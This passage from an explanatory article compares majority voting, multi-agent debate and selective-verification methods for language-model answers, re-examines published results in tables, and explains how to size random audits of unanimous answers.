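Still, the vote was a weak baseline on these questions, because three different answers have no majority and the vote amounted to picking one of them. Seven more samples would have taken as many calls as the debate and might have produced a clear winner. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the arguments.

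The ranking of the methods also changed with the task. On 150 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, Llama scored 83.3% with a vote and 60.7% with debate. Ministral scored 90.7% with a single answer, 79.3% with debate and 74.7% with a vote. Some of Ministral's samples at a temperature of 0.7 contained broken arithmetic or no answer that the program could extract. A short trial on labelled questions would have revealed this problem before anyone relied on the vote.

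### Where debate is safe and where it is needed

Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement shows where debate is safe but not where it is needed. They call debate safe when all three samples differ, because debate then replaced a right answer with a wrong one on only 2.7% of questions, compared with 14% when the samples were unanimous. But these are percentages of all questions in each group, including those the vote had already got wrong. The next table shows Llama's losses as a share of right answers and its recoveries as a share of wrong ones.

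| The three samples | Questions | Vote right | Losses | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 66 | 18 (27% of right answers) | 17 (28% of wrong answers) |
| Split two to one | 99 | 43 | 17 (40%) | 14 (25%) |
| All differ | 74 | 12 | 2 (17%) | 16 (26%) |

When all the samples differed, the vote was right only 16% of the time, which gave just 12 right answers. Debate turned two of them wrong, but 12 answers are too few to show that these were less likely to become wrong than the others. With Ministral, debate turned nine of about 18 right answers wrong when the samples all differed, and only eight of about 72 when they agreed.

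Li and colleagues also found that debates that began with a right majority were more likely to lose it when the agents initially disagreed. Initial disagreement predicted these losses with an AUROC of 0.88. So debate looks safe on questions with initial disagreement mainly because most of the answers are already wrong, which leaves few right answers to lose.

The other half of the claim, that disagreement doesn't show where debate is needed, is partly right. Llama's debates corrected about a quarter of the wrong answers whether or not the samples had agreed, so disagreement didn't identify the errors that debate could fix. But errors were more common when the samples disagreed, so debate corrected the answer on 22% of the questions where all three samples differed, compared with 13% of the unanimous ones.

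The abstract overstates how many of debate's corrections a disagreement rule would miss. It gives 66% as the share that had unanimous votes, but the detailed results show 17 of 47, or 36%. The figure reaches 66% only if it includes the 14 corrections where the samples split two to one, a disagreement that a person can see. Sending the questions with split votes to debate would still have done more harm than good, because debate corrected 14 answers there but lost 17 right ones.

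The unanimous errors are the bigger problem for someone deciding whether to accept an answer. About 61 of the 127 unanimous answers were wrong, and the rule would have passed all of them. This error rate is extreme and comes from a small model on hard questions.

Asking the model to criticize its own answers didn't expose these errors. Hu and colleagues had Llama give one reason why each unanimous answer might be wrong and then decide whether to keep the answer. It changed all 127, including the 66 that were right. The wording of the prompt may have caused this, but because Llama changed every answer, the changes didn't show which ones were wrong.

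Debate also left 48 of the 74 flagged answers wrong, so if a mistake would be serious, those questions should go to a person even after a debate. If mistakes are less serious, the debates may be worth their price. Llama's debates took 518 calls and gained 14 right answers, or 37 calls per right answer, which cost less than two cents at the study's prices. Ministral's debates took 130 calls per right answer gained.

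### Other rules for deciding when to look further

One can also use a single answer to decide whether to hold a debate. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, AAAI 2026) presents a method for this. The model answers the question, argues for an alternative and states its confidence in each. A small classifier then uses 41 features of the text, such as hedging words and readability, to decide whether to hold a debate. The researchers trained the classifier on labelled answers from two other datasets.

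They compared this method with DOWN, which starts a debate when the model's confidence score is low. These are their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on two of six tests, with the average number of tokens per question.

| Method | MedQA accuracy | MedQA tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 76.6% | 653 | 71.3% | 618 |
| Vote of five | 77.3% | 3,482 | 74.5% | 3,622 |
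| Debate on every question | 81.9% | 4,034 | 76.4% | 3,446 |
| DOWN | 79.2% | 1,161 | 72.6% | 812 |
| iMAD | 82.0% | 1,300 | 84.8% | 1,025 |

On MedQA, iMAD matched the accuracy of full debate with a third of the tokens. On GSM8K, it was much more accurate than full debate because the debates it skipped would have changed right answers to wrong ones on 11.3% of the questions and corrected wrong answers on only 2.9%.

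The GSM8K baselines look weak, however. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, got 90% on that test in Gorbett and Jana's experiments. Fan and colleagues capped outputs at 512 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short. Their default temperature was 0, and if they also used it for the vote, the five samples would have been nearly identical.

iMAD is also less useful for deciding whether to accept an answer than its accuracy suggests. It sent 13.5% of the MedQA questions to debate and kept the first answer to the rest, of which about 18% were wrong. This is partly deliberate, because the classifier tries to skip errors that debate can't fix as well as answers that are already right. That saves tokens, but a person who sees that iMAD skipped the debate can't tell whether the answer is right or beyond repair.

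A two-stage scheme can also use a second model, rather than a debate, to check only the borderline answers. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) drew ten samples from one model and measured how much their meanings differed. They accepted the answer if the samples differed very little and rejected it if they differed a lot. Otherwise, they drew ten samples from a second model and compared the two sets.

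With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the largest gain in AUROC averaged 0.07 to 0.10 on three sets of factual questions. Keeping 95% of that gain required consulting the second model on 72% to 86.5% of the questions, so the scheme avoided only 13.5% to 28% of the calls. That is a modest reduction given the extra work of choosing thresholds on labelled questions. Consulting the second model on only 40% to 49% of the questions would still give 70% of the gain.

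Because the second model never checks the most consistent answers, it would be better to reserve some of its calls for those.

### Random audits of unanimous answers

If a person checks only the answers on which samples disagree, they never learn how many unanimous answers are wrong. A labelled test set gives an initial estimate, but it goes out of date when people ask different questions or the provider changes the model. They can fix this by also checking some randomly chosen unanimous answers with a method that doesn't rely on the model.

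An auditor has to pick answers at random. Auditing the ones that look doubtful will miss the convincing mistakes, and auditing the ones that are easy to check may turn up fewer errors than usual.

The size of the audit depends on the error rate the person wants to rule out. If a share p of the unanimous answers is wrong, the probability that n randomly chosen ones contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, the person needs an n that makes this probability 5% or less:

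n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For an error rate of 1%, that means 299 answers without a mistake. If the audit does turn up mistakes, it must be larger to support the same conclusion. With k mistakes, the probability of finding k or fewer at error rate p must be at most 5%, which gives these sizes:

| Error rate to rule out | No mistakes found | One mistake found | Two mistakes found |
|---|---|---|---|
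| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The person should fix the size of the audit before starting. If they extend it after every mistake until the numbers look acceptable, the 95% confidence no longer holds. They should leave some margin, because a small audit can fail even when the answers are good enough. If the true error rate is 0.5%, an audit of 299 answers has only a 22% chance of containing no mistakes.

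A company that gets 700 unanimous answers a week and audits 5% of them, or 35, will need nearly nine weeks to check 299 answers. A serious problem would show up much sooner. If 61 of 127 unanimous answers are wrong, as with Llama on MuSiQue, five random checks will find at least one mistake about 96% of the time. Checking a handful of answers before planning a larger audit therefore makes sense.

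A single audit across all categories can miss a high error rate in one of them. Suppose 95% of the questions are arithmetic, with no unanimous errors, and 5% are about history, where a fifth of the unanimous answers are wrong. The overall error rate is only 1%, and an audit of 299 answers would include about 15 on history. If mistakes about history matter, the history answers need their own audit.

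Audits work best where an error rate of a few percent is tolerable. The pharmacist checking doses needs a much lower rate, so she is better off looking up every dose.
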